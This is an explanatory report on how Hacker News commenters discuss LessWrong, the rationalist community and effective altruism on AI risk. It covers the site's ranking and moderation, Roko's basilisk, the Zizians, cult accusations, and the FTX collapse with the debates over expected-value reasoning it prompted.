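# How Hacker News commenters view LessWrong, the rationalists and effective altruists on AI risk

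## Hacker News and the communities its commenters argue about

Hacker News is a link-sharing and discussion site for programmers and startup founders. The programmer and investor Paul Graham launched it in February 2007, and Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he co-founded, owns and funds it. For years its commenters have argued about the communities that first pressed the case that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity (called "AI risk" here). The rationalists are a community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his forum LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and it became a major funder of AI safety work. Many people belong to both. Some commenters take their warnings about AI seriously, some think the warnings are mistaken, and others dismiss the people behind them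 as a cult. Critics gained another argument in November 2022 with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's largest donors.

### How the site decides what a reader sees

Hacker News users submit links or short texts, and other users vote them up. According to its FAQ, the site ranks a story by dividing its points by a power of the time since it was submitted, so a story sinks unless it keeps getting votes. Comments in a thread are ranked the same way. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) reports that the software re-ranked a story when someone voted for it, and otherwise re-ranked one random story from the top 50 every 30 seconds. A story that had stopped getting votes could therefore stay higher than the formula would place it for many minutes.

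The FAQ lists other influences on rank: user flags, anti-abuse software, weights on particular accounts or sites, moderator action, and software that demotes "overheated" discussions. In 2013, according to *How Hacker News ranking really works*, a thread with more comments than votes counted as controversial and lost rank. A quarrel over whether the rationalists are a cult can easily meet that condition, so it may drop off the front page while people are still arguing, leaving only those who already care about the subject to continue.

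A Hacker News user needs 501 points of karma (roughly, upvotes received minus downvotes) to vote a comment down, and a comment with enough downvotes turns pale but stays on the page. In *An Update on Hacker News*, Sam Altman (2014), then Y Combinator's president, reported that the software had briefly removed heavily downvoted comments altogether. He wrote that the team reversed the change after users objected that it punished unpopular opinions too severely.

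Flags have a stronger effect than downvotes. Anyone with a little over 30 karma can flag a post as unfit for the site. The moderator Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, has explained that flags push a story down the ranking and that enough of them kill it. The software then closes the story to new comments and hides it from everyone who has not turned on the "showdead" setting. Flags can also kill comments, but other users can restore a dead story or comment by vouching for it. A newcomer who opens a thread therefore first sees the comments that earlier readers liked, with greyed-out dissent lower down and dead comments hidden.

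The Hacker News guidelines ask commenters to respond to the strongest plausible reading of what someone says, and forbid sneering, shallow dismissals and ideological battle. Altman (2015) announced another rule, "Avoid gratuitous negativity", in *New Hacker News Guideline*, and explained that criticism was welcome if it had substance. In about November 2025 dang conceded that moderation is uneven, mainly because the moderators don't come close to seeing everything. An insult may therefore stay up simply because no moderator read it.

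### Yudkowsky, LessWrong, the rationalists and effective altruism

Yudkowsky is a self-taught American writer on AI who left school early. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on making advanced AI safe. According to *History of Less Wrong*, he first tried to teach Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and failed. He then worked on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required, hoping to find and train other people to do it.

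Yudkowsky started LessWrong as a community forum in early 2009, seeding it with the posts he had been writing since November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Readers know the main body of those posts as the Sequences. The forum ranks posts by votes, as Hacker News does, but a LessWrong user's vote gains weight as the user gains karma, so established members have more say over what others see. LessWrong became the main public meeting place for people working on AI risk, although its early readers did not all share Yudkowsky's chief worry. In *2012 Survey Results* (2012), which covers 1,195 responses from LessWrong readers, 13.5% chose "unfriendly AI" as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, while 23% chose an engineered pandemic and 14.5% chose environmental collapse.

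The rationalists are a wider group than LessWrong's users and are unrelated to the philosophical school of the same name. Several of LessWrong's best writers started their own blogs. The best known was Slate Star Codex, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander began in 2013. Sheon Han's *Rat Traps*, a critical but fond 2024 essay, traces this blogging scene and its influence in Silicon Valley, where words such as "updating" (changing one's mind on new evidence) and "Bayesian" became common. Han also counts the future founders of the AI company Anthropic as part of this world. He cites a 2024 survey of readers of Alexander's current blog in which 35% called themselves "liberal", 30% "social democratic" and about 20% libertarian, though outsiders often take rationalists for libertarians. That reputation had more basis in 2012, when 30% of LessWrong respondents called themselves libertarian.

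Effective altruism took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States, and focused first on global poverty. Its followers try to compare causes by how much good a given sum of money or career would do. Some of them concluded that preventing human extinction matters more than almost everything else, which led them to the problem Yudkowsky had started from. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* reports that 257 respondents to a survey of effective altruists first heard of the movement on LessWrong, more than by any other route, though it suggests that many probably already thought the same way when they found the forum.

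The overlap was never complete. Among effective altruists who reported their 2013 donations, the three largest recipients were charities for the world's poor, and MIRI came fourth. Hacker News commenters often don't distinguish between these groups, and one who writes "the rationalists" or "the EAs" may mean LessWrong's readers, a charity's donors, the staff of an AI company, or all of them.

### Early readers in common, and the link to OpenAI

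Hacker News is two years older than LessWrong, and some of its users were following Yudkowsky's circle before LessWrong existed. *Timeline of the rationality community* links a Hacker News thread to a post of 17 November 2008 about the future of Overcoming Bias. The LessWrong surveys give a rough idea of later traffic between the sites. In 2011, 11 respondents said they had come to LessWrong from Hacker News, and in 2012, 20 did. The 2012 figure tied Hacker News with the blog Common Sense Atheism at the top of the list of named sites, but it was under 2% of everyone who answered. Overcoming Bias and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, each accounted for about 22%.

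The two readerships looked alike in other ways. Asked to describe LessWrong in 140 characters, one respondent to the 2012 survey wrote, "HN for even bigger nerds." In the same survey, 29% of respondents gave practical computing as their profession, and more than a third had started a business, planned to, or were considering it.

LessWrong seems to have lost some of its goodwill on Hacker News early. In the discussion of that survey's draft questions, a LessWrong commenter wrote that the forum had once been quite popular on Hacker News, and complained that people there and on Reddit now brought up Roko's basilisk to mock LessWrong. (The basilisk is a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew of it and did not help create it.) This is one person's recollection, and the survey figures neither confirm nor contradict it because they count arrivals, not opinions.

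Y Combinator is tied to the AI industry through Altman, who ran the firm from 2014 to 2019, helped found OpenAI in 2015, and is now OpenAI's chief executive. He also announced the forum's rule against gratuitous negativity, and OpenAI is one of the companies that its commenters argue about most. Y Combinator's ownership doesn't necessarily bias the threads. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the team is editorially independent and moderates less, not more, when Y Combinator or one of its startups is the topic, though outsiders can't easily check this.

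### How far anyone can measure a forum's attitude

No known study measures what Hacker News commenters think of LessWrong, the rationalists or effective altruism. Existing figures describe the general mood on the site or attitudes there toward AI.

The broadest figures come from Philipp Dubach's *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, which he updated in March 2026. Dubach ran a sample of 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments through a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive or negative. Nearly 65% came out negative. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points, 27% more than the average of 28 for all posts. That overall average includes the negative posts, so the gap between them and the rest must be wider. If the 65% share holds for posts alone, the others averaged only about 14 points.

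Dubach warns that his classifier may be miscalibrated towards negativity. To test this, he compared three older text classifiers and three large language models, and all six leaned negative, though by different amounts. He also doesn't claim that negativity earns votes, since a controversial subject may attract both criticism and attention. The breadth of the label is a greater problem for this report. Dubach counts criticism of technology, doubts about announcements and complaints about industry practice as negative, and he judges most of the negativity substantive and not toxic. A careful objection to Yudkowsky's reasoning and a jeer at his followers would both count as negative, and quite possibly an angry defence of him would too.

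Commenters argued over this point in an August 2025 thread, *When did AI take over Hacker News?* The thread was about a blog post that used AI to sort the site's AI stories by sentiment and described one popular essay as "pretty negative". The user rising-sky thought it was a fair essay about whether people want the future that AI's promoters describe. ryandrake complained that even a polite question now counts as negative on Hacker News. Dylan16807 replied that criticism is negative by definition but can still be good.

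A second project, *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026), deals only with AI. The user easygenes published it for April Fools' Day 2026, and called it "part joke" and partly an attempt to check a personal impression that the site had turned gloomy. easygenes used an AI judge to score the top posts and their top comments back to 2010 for "disgruntled AI pessimism", in more than 300,000 separate judgments. By that measure, pessimism had doubled every year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and was on course to keep doubling. It was at a record high in the weeks before publication.

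The project's judge scored every kind of gloom about AI. Despite the word "doom" in its title, the project did not track belief in AI catastrophe or opinions of the people who warn of it. A programmer who expects to lose their job to AI and thinks the rationalists are ridiculous would raise the score. The rising score is therefore compatible with growing sympathy for LessWrong, growing contempt for it, or no change in opinion.

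Readers' own impressions of Hacker News are unreliable, if the site's moderator, dang, is right. For years he has argued that people on every side of a charged subject come to believe the site is against them. In 2020 he argued that Hacker News has so many comments, with such a wide spread of views, that every reader meets some that grate. Readers remember those far better than the ones they agree with, so they come to see the site as hostile. He called this the "notice-dislike bias". Elsewhere he collected labels that users have given the site, among them "the libertarian tech bro site" and "a haven for alt-right trolls and hateful abusers", and said that complaints of the opposite bias are plentiful too. In another comment, he argued that Hacker News should be more prone to the problem than its rivals, because Reddit divides its users by topic and Twitter by whom they follow, while everyone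 on Hacker News reads the same threads and keeps running into opponents.

The August 2025 thread fits the pattern. midzer wrote that criticism of AI gets downvoted, while alansammarone and ronsor wrote that praise of it does. jraph, who had posted many comments against AI, reported getting more upvotes than downvotes. righthand predicted that at least half the front page would be about AI after the weekend, but debesyla checked the next day and counted six AI stories out of 29.

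johnfn thought dang's theory too general, replying that hostility over AI differs in kind from earlier quarrels. He had been an early enthusiast for the programming language TypeScript and had met plenty of people who disliked it, but none who called the things he built with it embarrassing, as critics of AI had done. dang attributed the difference to stronger feelings about AI. The exchange is relevant to the rationalists because they too attract remarks about their character as well as their arguments. Both sides would complain whether the site was evenly split or four commenters in five held the same view, so dang's examples show that impressions are unreliable but do not establish the actual balance of opinion.

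A proper count would need comments that Hacker News leaves out of its public data. The user potsandpans told dang that nobody can know the biases of the community or its moderators, because the site does not release enough data. dang explained, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that the team had removed first dead posts and later flagged ones from the public feed because other sites were displaying them as ordinary comments. A count of attacks on rationalists or effective altruists based on that feed would miss the flagged ones, which are likely to include the most abusive.

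## The view that the rationalists are a cult

Some Hacker News commenters think the whole rationalist community behaves like a cult, with a founder, a founding text and an expected apocalypse. Others make the narrower charge that it keeps producing small cults while most of its members lead ordinary lives. There is much more evidence for the narrower charge, and some rationalists accept it, but commenters often argue as if proving one proved the other. In 2025 much of the argument concerned killings linked to the Zizians, a small group that had split from the community. Commenters also cite Roko's basilisk, an older example.

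### Roko's basilisk

The basilisk began as a July 2010 LessWrong post in which a user called Roko argued that even an AI built to serve humanity's values might punish people for not helping to create it. Readers named the argument after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument supposedly put a person in danger. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, lays out the argument step by step.

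The argument builds on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the wiki's version, both get $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends it. It recommends defecting even against an exact copy of oneself, although the two copies will make the same choice and would do better by cooperating. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, which takes such correlations into account. Two players who follow it, and know this about each other, can cooperate even when separated in time.

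Roko replaced the bargain with a threat. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob, a powerful AI, will exist later. If Alice knows Bob's program exactly and sees that he will hurt her unless she leaves him money, his threat can influence her before he exists. Roko reasoned that a benevolent AI would want to exist as soon as possible, and so might commit itself to punishing anyone who knew of the risks to humanity but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about the argument were the most likely targets, because they could best imagine the AI's reasoning. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. The LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* therefore says that writers who describe the basilisk as a threat meant to raise money for AI research have it backwards.

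Most LessWrong users who replied thought Roko was wrong. An AI that already exists gains nothing by torturing people over decisions they have already made, and it would do better to let them believe the threat and never carry it out. A decision theory that allows agents to keep bargains doesn't require them to give in to blackmail, and a person known never to give in makes a poor target. The person threatened would also have to understand the future AI in great detail. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried.

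His first response had been much less calm. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. Roko had mentioned someone at Yudkowsky's institute who was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky said the ban was partly to prevent nightmares and partly because thinking about such blackmailers in enough detail might give them a motive to act. Later, on Reddit, he called his outburst foolish and denied that he had ever thought Roko's scenario correct. He explained that he had worried some variant of it might be harmful, and that reading it did nobody any good.

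In 2010, Yudkowsky wrote that it takes real cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" and scolded Roko for not keeping quiet about it. A reader could fairly conclude that he saw some danger in the idea, and his later account does not entirely dispel that impression. Outsiders concluded that LessWrong's users believed in the idea, and the ban kept those users from explaining on their own forum that they didn't. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, became the main source for the story. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki, no outlet calling LessWrong users believers has cited any evidence except the moderation. The wiki belongs to the community, which has a reason to play the episode down, though the wiki also reproduces Yudkowsky's outburst at length.

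By 2012, a LessWrong user was complaining that people on Hacker News brought up Roko's basilisk to mock LessWrong, and commenters were still doing so in 2025. In a thread about the Zizians early that year, one commenter wrote that most people who think their way into untestable questions go back to living, but some lie awake worrying that an AI will forever torture a copy of them. In the August thread *Why are there so many rationalist cults?*, NoMoreNicksLeft joked about a frightened newcomer who first gets sensible advice about staying calm. "Then they sic Roko's Basilisk on you," and within two weeks the newcomer is "a gibbering lunatic". In the same thread, UltraSane said that the basilisk argument needs a number of huge assumptions and that it was shocking anyone takes it seriously.

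Commenters use the basilisk to suggest that people who trust a chain of logic over common sense can frighten themselves with anything. It also gives the supposed cult an equivalent of hell, alongside its apocalypse. This criticism is fair of Roko's post, and perhaps of the person who had nightmares, but it is weak evidence about everyone else, since most of those who answered Roko rejected the argument. There is even less evidence that rationalists use the basilisk on recruits. According to the misconceptions post, sites that describe it as a tool of persuasion never give an example of anyone using it that way.

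### The Zizians and a former insider's explanation

The Zizians take their nickname from Ziz, a blogger whose ideas they follow. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) describes them as a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists and reports links to six violent deaths. Brennan's account includes a sword attack on a landlord, a shootout with police and the later killing of the landlord, who was the main witness in a case against several members.

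In the early 2025 thread, a commenter who claimed to be a former member of "that world" and a former roommate of one of Ziz's friends tried to explain how this could happen. The commenter partly blamed the rationalists' fondness for long chains of reasoning, which other commenters also blame for the rationalists' views on AI. The commenter also blamed their habit of valuing an action by multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. By that calculation, even a tiny chance of an infinitely bad outcome outweighs every ordinary harm, so a person can justify murder to prevent it.

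The commenter also called some of the community's leaders extremely egotistical and accused them of treating critics as liars who meant harm. Members who pride themselves on thinking freely, the commenter argued, have no outside check when their thinking gets stuck in a bad loop. Many are also odd people who have never felt at home anywhere else. The commenter had felt the same way and had found it hard to leave. Transgender members, whom much of the world rejects, may be especially vulnerable to anyone who welcomes them. The commenter thought isolation, strong in-group defences and apocalyptic stakes together made "pretty much perfect conditions for a cult. Or multiple cults, really."

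Further down, the same commenter wrote that they took AI risk "pretty seriously" and feared, among other things, that a totalitarian government could use AI to read through every phone call in a country. So someone who knew the community from inside could think it a breeding ground for cults and still share some of its worries, though some threads treat the cult charge as an answer to the warnings about AI.

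One commenter defended the rationalists, saying they have some of the smartest people and best blogs and are less prone to bias than most online communities. Another doubted that reasoning had anything to do with the violence. This commenter could not picture anyone deducing from flawed axioms that they should stab their landlord, and thought the philosophy was "meaningless patter" on top of an ordinary cult.

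Brennan takes the opposite view. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that these groups' main problem was their beliefs, though social isolation and other dynamics between members made it worse. The Zizians had argued seriously and coherently for years for an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened. The man accused of killing the landlord seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog, so direct pressure from a leader is a poor explanation of what he allegedly did. Brennan concedes that any account of what happened inside the group is speculative, because there are no former members to interview.

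### The Aaronson thread and SneerClub

In June 2025 Hacker News users discussed "Guess I'm a Rationalist Now", a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Many of the complaints were about conceit. One commenter wrote that the post had helped them see that they disliked the movement's absolutist tone and the people in it who would be embarrassed to have no opinion on a subject. They had found this tolerable until rationalists became so sure that AI would end the world, even though it might prove "rather benign and more boring than expected". In reply, a user compared the rationalists to clever teenagers, and added that most such teenagers have someone to tell them to stop being foolish, but money and the internet can protect a person from that correction.

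A more sympathetic commenter saw value in thinking rigorously and questioning what everyone believes, but advised rechecking the premises whenever an argument heads toward a conclusion that clashes with history or common sense. All of these criticisms could apply to a group that isn't a cult. Many academic departments include people who hate to admit ignorance, and commenters in one branch of the same thread were soon arguing confidently about free will.

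Other commenters simply jeered. One wrote of Aaronson, "I guess he's a rhinoceros now", an allusion to Eugène Ionesco's play in which townspeople turn into rhinoceroses one after another. The same commenter compared the gathering in Aaronson's post to Galt's Gulch, the hidden refuge of the gifted in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Another said the name LessWrong was a falsely modest way of saying "MoreRight".

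The user pja of SneerClub, a forum devoted to mocking LessWrong and related communities, collected several of these remarks and wrote that Hacker News was being "surprisingly on point with this one". The word "surprisingly" suggests that pja had thought of Hacker News as friendly to rationalists, whereas the LessWrong user who complained in 2012 had thought it hostile. Opinion on the site may have changed in the 13 years between their posts, but the difference also fits dang's theory that each side notices its opponents and decides that the site belongs to them.

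Though the SneerClub discussion was approving, blakestacey criticized one Hacker News comment quoted there as too generous to effective altruism. Its author, jhbadger, thought the movement had begun as a reasonable effort to find the best charities and had gradually become absurd. blakestacey thought plenty of effective altruists "were bonkers all along".

### Brennan's article and the people who commented on it

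Brennan's article drew the largest of the three discussions for which this report has a count. The thread had 383 points and 584 comments about ten hours after the article's submission in August 2025, according to frontpage, a site that copies Hacker News threads.

Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with groups around the community, including exes and former clients. These ties gave Brennan access that outsiders rarely get, but also a personal interest in the conclusion. Brennan estimates that the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Staff at one of them, Leverage Research, began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and many came to take the occult literally.

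Brennan attributes the trouble partly to the Sequences' implied promise that anyone who learns to think better can join a small elite shaping humanity's future. This promise appeals most to people whose lives are going badly. Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously" (acting on everything a belief implies) and "agency" (pursuing a goal even when that means breaking rules). Both become dangerous when the belief is wrong. The expectation that AI will soon end humanity adds pressure, because people who lack the skills to help may attach themselves to any project that seems important.

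The healthy groups differed from the harmful ones in their daily routines. Members of a successful group house learned to drive and found programming jobs. In the bad groups, people had tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip betrayed their comrades. Brennan recommends having friends outside the community, keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and distrusting any long argument for hurting people.

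Many commenters ignored all this. skrebbel complained that most comments so far were knee-jerk mockery, and that the article had already handled their points better. noqc said the article was obviously meant to show that rationalism was a cult. handoflixue replied that its author was a rationalist, and noqc admitted the mistake after reading the whole article. But a_bonobo compared the conversation about the last chip to the self-criticism sessions of the Japanese United Red Army, which beat 12 of its own members to death. throwanem objected that an insider would never question the movement's basic assumptions, and so could not explain why it produces cults.

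Some of the best comments added to Brennan's explanation. dfabulich argued that rationalists learn to ignore any intuition or custom they cannot justify, including those that protect people from would-be cult leaders. kelseyfrog described a "double update", in which rationalists first loosen their existing beliefs to be open-minded, then revise them again based on the evidence. If some evidence is ten times more likely when a strange claim is true than when it is false, it should raise belief in the claim from 1% to about 9%, but someone who has first loosened that 1% to 10% will end up at about 53%.

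The commenter pavlov, who had thought of rationalists as people who wrote wordy fan fiction, compared them to Scientology. He or she wrote that learning about the killings and the demons must be like having read one pulp novel by L. Ron Hubbard in the 1950s and discovering decades later that he ran a religion. Another commenter objected that the article concerned a few rare subgroups of a large, scattered movement, and challenged readers to name any "-ism" without a violent splinter. One person answered with Dadaism, and another pointed out that the violent "-isms" include fascism, which makes the comparison a weak defence. AIPedant, who did not admire Yudkowsky, considered him wrong about the science but "a decent and basically reasonable guy", and thought Hubbard was more like the Zizians.

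Judging whether rationalists are unusually prone to cults or violence requires comparing their rates with other people's. The commenter bubblyworld made this point by asking how often other people form strange groups. Using a community size of 166,385 and an American homicide rate of 5.763 per 100,000, one commenter calculated that about 9.6 members would be killed in an ordinary year, and suggested that the number of killers would be similar or somewhat lower. The Zizians' total was below ten.

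An opponent replied that much American homicide involves gangs, drugs and poverty, so the rate for rationalists should be far lower. They also asked why ordinary murders were relevant to killings inspired by an ideology. The first commenter asked for better statistics and listed other complications, including the members' sex, age and country. Nobody in the exchange had a reliable count of rationalists. Even with one, a low murder rate would not answer the objection about motive, because rationalist ideas could still have played a part in these deaths.

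Commenters also disputed Brennan's claim that rationalists had reached correct views on Covid while many others were dismissing it. pavlov thought that agreeing with the World Health Organization was nothing special. skybrian replied that the organisation did not declare a pandemic until 11 March 2020, and that some rationalists, along with other people, had been earlier. A warning on a rationalist blog had led skybrian to alert another forum. But a commenter who had worked at the *British Medical Journal* remembered hearing in January that Covid would be serious, and spending the weeks until lockdown preparing the company to work from home. The commenter called the idea that rationalists alone saw it coming "a marketing lie". This account refutes that idea, but Brennan had not claimed that rationalists were the only ones. Being early still counts in their favour, though other people who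 were paying attention were early too.

The commenter jmoggr had visited LessWrong's "campus" several times and found people kind and patient, even when told that some of their beliefs were dumb. cynicalkane, who did not think LessWrong was a cult, replied that cults also recruit people by welcoming them warmly. By that reasoning, the kindness jmoggr described does not count in the community's favour.

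A member of a rationalist group outside the Bay Area argued that the community is not a cult, because it has no formal membership and its members freely criticise their own celebrities. The commenter conceded that it attracts people who want someone to tell them how to think, and that sometimes a would-be leader cuts a few of them off from everyone else, including other rationalists. In a city with hundreds of rationalists, nobody notices when five stop coming, and the commenter did not know how a community with open meetings could prevent this. Brennan advises staying friends with people who are drifting into such a group and not making them defend it. Some Leverage researchers grew tired of apologising for their employer at rationalist parties, and they lost touch with the wider community as they stopped going.

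## FTX and distrust of effective altruist money in AI safety

Critics of effective altruism gained an objection unrelated to cults when FTX collapsed. The exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had built his reputation on plans to give away his fortune, and he had taken his customers' money. Hacker News commenters still cite the case when they argue about who pays for AI safety work and why AI companies warn the public about their own products.

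### The collapse and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried founded FTX with Gary Wang in 2019. He had also co-founded Alameda Research, a trading firm, and in early November 2022 it emerged that much of Alameda's wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. *FTX collapse*, a summary page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, puts FTX's liquid assets at less than $1 billion against liabilities of $9 billion, and cites a Reuters report that at least $1 billion of customers' money was missing. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, though the page wrongly gives 2 November. A year later a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all counts, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

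Sam Bankman-Fried's money reached AI safety largely through the FTX Future Fund, which made grants in 2022 for work on humanity's long-term future. He had also invested in Anthropic, and within days of FTX's collapse a forum user asked whether the company would have to return the money.

The fund's team resigned hours before the bankruptcy filing. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund, and that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. They did not give a total for those grants. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the EA movement and had been an unpaid adviser to the fund, was one of the five who signed. According to one critic, the fund had given $36.5 million to Effective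 Ventures, a charity that MacAskill chaired.

When FTX collapsed, some charities that had expanded on its promise of funding were left with the costs. Scott Alexander (2022) recalled in *Open Thread 250* that FTX had asked charities what they could do with two or ten times as much money, then told them to go ahead because it would pay.

Charities that had received FTX grants feared that the bankruptcy lawyers would demand the money back. On the EA Forum, Yudkowsky urged people not to harm themselves by returning FTX money for work they had already done, and his post scored 466 points. Another post saying that grantees should return the money ended at minus one.

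Votes on the EA Forum give a rough idea of effective altruists' other reactions. The highest-scoring post on the forum's summary page, with 712 points, called fraud in the service of effective altruism unacceptable. A post defending Bankman-Fried got one point. In December 2022, a post by a member who said he approved of the community as much as he had before the collapse got 112 points and five comments. The next day, a post by an anonymous user who now approved of it less got 225 points and 96 comments. These votes leave out anyone who had already quit the forum in disgust. The damage seems to have lasted for some who stayed, since a popular post in April 2025 described members' habit of calling themselves merely "EA-adjacent" as a trauma left by FTX.

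### Whether FTX changed minds on Hacker News

In late 2025 Hacker News users discussed an article about the philosopher Peter Singer's influence on effective altruism. The thread, *A new book about the origins of Effective Altruism*, was on the front page with 126 points, and commenters repeatedly mentioned Bankman-Fried. The user Viliam1234 guessed from the comments that many people thought Bankman-Fried had invented the movement.

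Most of the criticism did not depend on Bankman-Fried. keiferski called effective altruism the perfect philosophy for rich people of doubtful morals because, under it, only the amount they give matters, not how they made their fortune or what kind of people they are. downrightmike compared it to the medieval church's sale of indulgences. Others disliked what they saw as smugness, or distrusted any attempt to put a number on doing good. One defender, noname120, drew up a "bingo card" of seven stock objections with a rebuttal to each, and only one objection mentioned Bankman-Fried.

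The main philosophical complaint is about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In a June 2026 exchange, paytonjjones traced the movement's troubles to this view. oncensher replied by citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in the 1950s that dropping atomic bombs on Japan was murder even if it saved lives on balance. Her objection to killing innocent people for a greater good also applies readily to stealing from them for that purpose.

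FTX therefore seems to have given an existing suspicion a famous example. It may also have spread the suspicion to people who had never thought about the movement, as Viliam1234's remark suggests. pjc50, who had a lot of sympathy for the movement's ideas, thought it owed the public an explanation of how a fraudster had become its best-known face, much as communists have to explain Stalin. But these comments were written three years after the collapse, so we can't tell from them what the commenters thought before it. The hostility was also not so widespread that everyone expected it, since cassepipe was surprised to see effective altruism "get so much flak" in the thread.

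### The mosquito-net calculation

Many commenters think the movement's way of reasoning leads to fraud. Effective altruists often compare actions by expected value, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. If only the total matters, a large enough benefit can outweigh any crime. A former insider partly blamed expected-value reasoning for the Zizians' violence.

In the June exchange, mswphd illustrated this with mosquito nets, which prevent malaria and are among the cheapest ways to save a life. The commenter wrote that a fraudster could spend a small part of the stolen money on nets and save more people than the fraud harmed. Even if some victims killed themselves, each theft would pay for many nets, so the lives saved would almost always exceed the lives lost.

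Suppose the fraud takes $1 billion from a million people, and the thief spends 1% of it on nets. In the late 2025 thread, weepinbell cited the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that a good charity can save a life for $3,000 to $5,500. At $5,000 per life, the thief's $10 million saves 2,000 people. If one victim in 10,000 commits suicide, the fraud kills 100 people. The thief can claim to have saved 1,900 lives on balance and still has $990 million.

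mswphd was replying to oncensher, who had separated objections to utilitarianism itself from the difficulty of applying it. Most of the classical utilitarians, oncensher wrote, thought that people should generally follow ordinary morality because they are so likely to get the calculation wrong. mswphd doubted that there was a correct calculation to get wrong, and asked what data anyone would need to do it in advance. Did Bankman-Fried estimate the suicide rate among victims of Ponzi schemes before he started?

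A utilitarian can answer that the sum leaves out most of the harm. It counts deaths but not lost savings, and it leaves out the chance of being caught. In this case, getting caught meant that charities were promised money that nobody would pay. The sum also credits the fraud with money the thief might have earned honestly. lesuorac made a similar point about Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate who had strikes broken and later paid for thousands of libraries. lesuorac argued that Carnegie's business would have made money anyway, so he could have built the libraries without hurting the strikers. In lesuorac's view, the libraries do not excuse what he did to them.

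lesuorac also doubted that taking billions by fraud and donating some of it was good for society on balance. 8note replied that it could be, if the victims would never have donated or would have chosen worse charities. This reply helps the critics more than the utilitarians, because it shows how easily someone who wants to justify a theft can find another assumption that does so. As mikkupikku put it, such reasoning gives a free licence to any sociopath who can invent "handwavy math" about the disaster that their misdeeds will prevent.

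The movement's leaders reject the inference. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), MacAskill wrote that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and that if FTX had misused its customers' funds, Bankman-Fried must have thought himself above such considerations. MacAskill had published the same view shortly before the collapse in *What We Owe the Future*, which noname120 quoted as saying that it is wrong to do harm even when doing so brings about the best outcome. Critics can still ask why anyone who judges actions mainly by their total benefit would follow this rule when breaking it would do more good.

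Bankman-Fried may never have made such a calculation. nbouscal, a former Alameda employee who commented beneath the Future Fund team's statement, remembered him as believing that rules did not apply to him and tending to think that the ends justified the means. But nbouscal did not blame effective altruism for Bankman-Fried's character, and suspected that he cared more about power than about doing good, a guess nbouscal told readers to give hardly any weight. noname120 cited a BBC report that Bankman-Fried had agreed that his ethical approach was "mostly a front". If it was, the mosquito-net argument describes a justification he could have used, and his crime is weak evidence of how expected-value reasoning affects people who believe in it.

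John_Maxwell, another forum commenter, thought it too comfortable to assume that Bankman-Fried was unlike other effective altruists. He proposed that anyone tempted to break ordinary moral rules for the greater good should first work through a massive checklist of ways they might be wrong, and bring in outside observers if possible.

### Trust in people who mean well

The June exchange began when massagedpelican wrote that effective altruists are over-represented among people working on AI at large technology companies. iamacyborg replied, "They performed famously well at FTX." whimsicalism answered sarcastically that FTX must have disproved the idea of giving to effective charities, so it was time to go back to donating to church.

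notahacker replied that FTX had disproved something else: the idea that people deserve unquestioning trust because they say they want to do good, even when their notion of the greater good happens to require them to become enormously rich. notahacker thought Bankman-Fried had probably been sincere, and had expected to win back the missing money and do great things with it. This criticism therefore applies whether or not he meant what he said.

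There is some evidence that misplaced trust helped Bankman-Fried. Beneath the resignation statement from Beckstead and colleagues, Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among Alameda's early staff, wrote that Bankman-Fried had registered the firm in his own name although his co-founders had agreed to share it. Vaughan wrote that nobody saw this as a problem, because they trusted each other as effective altruists. Staff also complained that the firm did not keep its investors' money separate from its own, and many left in 2018. Vaughan did not accuse EA's leaders of knowing about any fraud, but believed that the complaints had circulated widely among them and had reached some members of the Future Fund team.

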